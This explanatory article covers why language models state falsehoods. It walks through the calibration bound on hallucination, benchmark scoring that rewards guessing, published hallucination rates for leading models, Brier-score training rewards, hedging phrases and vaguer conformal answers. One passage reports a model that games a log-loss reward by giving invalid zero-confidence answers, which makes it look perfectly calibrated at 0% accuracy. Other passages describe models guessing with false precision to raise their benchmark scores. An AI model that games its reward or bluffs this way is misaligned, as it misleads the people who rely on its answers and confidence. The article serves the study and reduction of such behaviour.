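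*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this reasoning to set a lower limit on how often a pretrained model states falsehoods. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the text. If you removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that its birthday no longer appeared in the text. By the same logic, the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that isn't in the training text. This is the Good-Turing estimate. The 200 birthdays indicate how many others the text leaves out, but they aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

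A calibrated model imitates its source, so about 20% of the birthdays it states will also be ones it never saw. It has no pattern to work them out from, so 364 in 365 of these will be wrong, which makes about 19.9% of all its birthday statements false. In simplified form, the bound is

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small error terms

According to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, one error term, which comes from the Good-Turing estimate, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of statements. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 statements and 0.1 for a million. *Innovation* (2026), which derives further lower bounds, notes that another term grows with the amount of training text, so without an extra assumption the bound gives no information once there is enough text.

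The bound covers only arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from other facts. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make errors about arithmetic, or about facts that tend to appear more than once in training, such as the titles of well-known books. The formula also doesn't reliably predict a particular model's error rate. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the coefficients fitted to the formula changed considerably with the model and the data.

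The lower bound on a model's error rate falls if the model is miscalibrated. A model that only repeated birthdays from its training text would make no errors, but it would give no probability to the 20% of statements that are new. Its miscalibration term would be 20%, which would reduce the bound to zero.

A better option is to abstain, because "I don't know" isn't a false statement, and neither is "sometime in the year". A model can keep a calibrated distribution over possible birthdays and still decline to name one, as long as the program doesn't have to print a sample from that distribution. Declining leaves the uncertainty at 8.5 bits, but the model no longer presents a guess as a fact. Base models seldom abstain because they imitate writers who mostly knew the birthdays they wrote down, so abstaining generally requires later training.

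### Why models guess anyway

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to teach abstention because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, like the training rewards that Kirichenko and colleagues suspected of discouraging abstention. A random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, so developers who choose models by their scores will favor guessing.

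Benchmarks that reward guessing also favour false precision. Someone who suspects a birthday is in autumn gets no credit for "sometime in autumn" but might get a point for "September 30". Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because they don't think adding a few hallucination tests would help much while those benchmarks still reward guessing.

One way to do this is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a grader wants a model to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t. The grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

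p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Putting both terms over 1 − t gives

(p − pt − t + pt) / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model that wants the highest score should answer only above the threshold.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score when p = 60% | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
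| 90% | 9 | −3 | Abstain |

The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. With a threshold of 75%, a model that is 90% confident but right 70% of the time will answer and lose 0.2 points per question on average. The decision to answer also shows only that the model's confidence is above the threshold, not by how much.

### How often the leading models guess

The net score on the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark follows this rule with a threshold of 50%, since a wrong answer loses 1 point. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

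The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that aren't right (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). The current version has 3,000 questions, and according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers them once, without tools.

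Rates for leading models range from 4% to 59%. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply a rate of about 57%.

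OpenAI's models had already improved on the benchmark's earlier version, where Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of the drop therefore came from the model declining to answer more often, not from learning more facts.

A high rate doesn't mean most of a model's answers are wrong. The next table gives the results as shares of all questions and adds a column for a grader who wants 90% confidence. The shares of wrong answers, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and the last column are approximate because they are based on the firm's rounded figures.

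| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if a wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. The rate can rise when a model learns something. If Fable 5.2 replaced "I don't know" with a right answer on one question in every hundred, its rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

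The best model depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.2 leads when the penalty is 1 point, and Argon leads when it is 9. The scores in the last column may be too low for the models that guess more, since they might have declined more questions if the prompt had stated the harsher penalty.

The hallucination rate also doesn't measure calibration. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but if it answers every question, all its failures are wrong answers and its rate is 100%. A model that refuses every question has a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates among the models tested, at 8%. The rate measures how often models answer when they would be wrong, but not whether their answers warned the reader that they might be wrong.

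Artificial Analysis' overall index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this benchmark and 5% to avoiding wrong answers. At least one prominent leaderboard therefore now rewards models for abstaining, though less than for answering correctly.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Instead of only deciding whether to answer, a model can state a probability. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues at MIT trained models to give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the reward, which is 1 or 0 for correctness minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

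p × (2q − q²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q²

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². So the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, and it scores higher when that chance is higher.

The reward above equals a weighted sum of the threshold rule's scores across all thresholds. If the model answers at each threshold t below q and abstains at the rest, and the grader gives each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t), the scores add up to 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

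Log loss also favours honest probabilities, but using it in place of the Brier score can reward a deliberately invalid answer more than an honest attempt. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 34% of the time. With log loss in bits, an honest attempt earns 0.34 on average for correctness and loses 0.92 for uncertainty, for a total of about −0.58. A deliberately invalid answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. Under the Brier reward, the honest attempt earns 0.34², or about 0.12, and remains the better choice.

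This happened in an experiment on an artificial task, where a model had to predict which of several options would come next. With the log reward, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence on nearly every question, so its calibration was almost perfect even though its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier reward, accuracy was 34.4%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2 percentage points.

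The Brier score in that experiment was 0.22. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 34.4% confidence would score 0.226, so the trained model's confidence was calibrated but barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. It may not have been possible to distinguish them better on this task.

The correctness part of the reward can make a model more accurate and so reduce its uncertainty, as ordinary training with a checker does. The Brier part trains the model to report the uncertainty it has. Asked for an obscure birthday, the model would ideally give a date with a stated confidence of 0.3%, and its uncertainty about the date would not change. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

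### Hedging words

People express doubt with phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely" more often than with percentages. These phrases would be informative even if a model used them unusually, as long as it used them consistently. For example, if "perhaps" always went with answers the model gives 80% of the time, a reader could learn that the word indicated that frequency.

Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each sentence in a reply, they sampled further replies to the same question and counted how many contradicted it. If 4 out of 10 did, they put the model's internal confidence in the sentence at 60%. They then averaged the confidence across all sentences containing a given uncertainty marker, and checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence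 in new sentences with the same marker.

Within one set of questions, the predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When the researchers applied an average from one set to a different set, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. For GPT-5, it rose from 11 to 26. A reader who had learned what "probably" means in GPT-5's answers on one subject would often misread it on another.

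Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but its phrases all stood for nearly the same level of confidence, which makes the confidence behind any one phrase easy to predict.

Most models did rank their phrases in a similar order across question sets. Much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it didn't change for one small model. So for many models, readers can learn more from whether a sentence is hedged than from which phrase hedges it.

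Hedging only reports uncertainty, and in these tests it did so coarsely. The tests also compared phrases with a model's consistency across samples, not with the truth. If a model repeated a popular misconception in every sample, its internal confidence would be 100%, and stating the misconception without a hedge would count as faithful.

### Less specific claims

A speaker who is unsure of an exact answer can give a vaguer one with more confidence. Suppose a model is asked many times when a bridge opened, and it answers 1931 in 40% of replies, 1932 in 25%, 1957 in 20% and 1930 in 15%. If these probabilities are calibrated, "1931" has a 40% chance of being right and "between 1930 and 1932" has an 80% chance.

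Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) automated this in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. Their method samples many answers and groups them by meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds others to form a set, closest in meaning first. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, it would add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 were more frequent, because the resulting set is easier to describe. A language model then writes a claim for each set that covers the answers in it.

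The method chooses how vague to make the claim by testing different levels of vagueness on questions with known answers. It picks a level that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that turn uncertain predictions into sets with a guaranteed chance of containing the truth. The guarantee holds on average over new questions of the same kind, not for any particular answer. It doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, because the known answers correct for their errors. Those answers are new input, but they are about the model's reliability, not the bridge.

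Jiang and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way was more accurate than GPT-4o on a hard set of factual questions. But they adjusted the grading so that it didn't penalise vague answers, and a vague answer can be correct but useless, such as "some day of the year" for someone's birthday.

The uncertainty about the bridge's exact year stays at 1.90 bits when the model gives its vaguer answer. The uncertainty about whether the bridge opened between 1930 and 1932 is 0.72 bits. The method answers this easier question instead of the original one, and the reader can see from the wording that the exact year is still uncertain. Unlike "probably 1931", the range has a definite meaning, so another person or program can check it or use it in a calculation.
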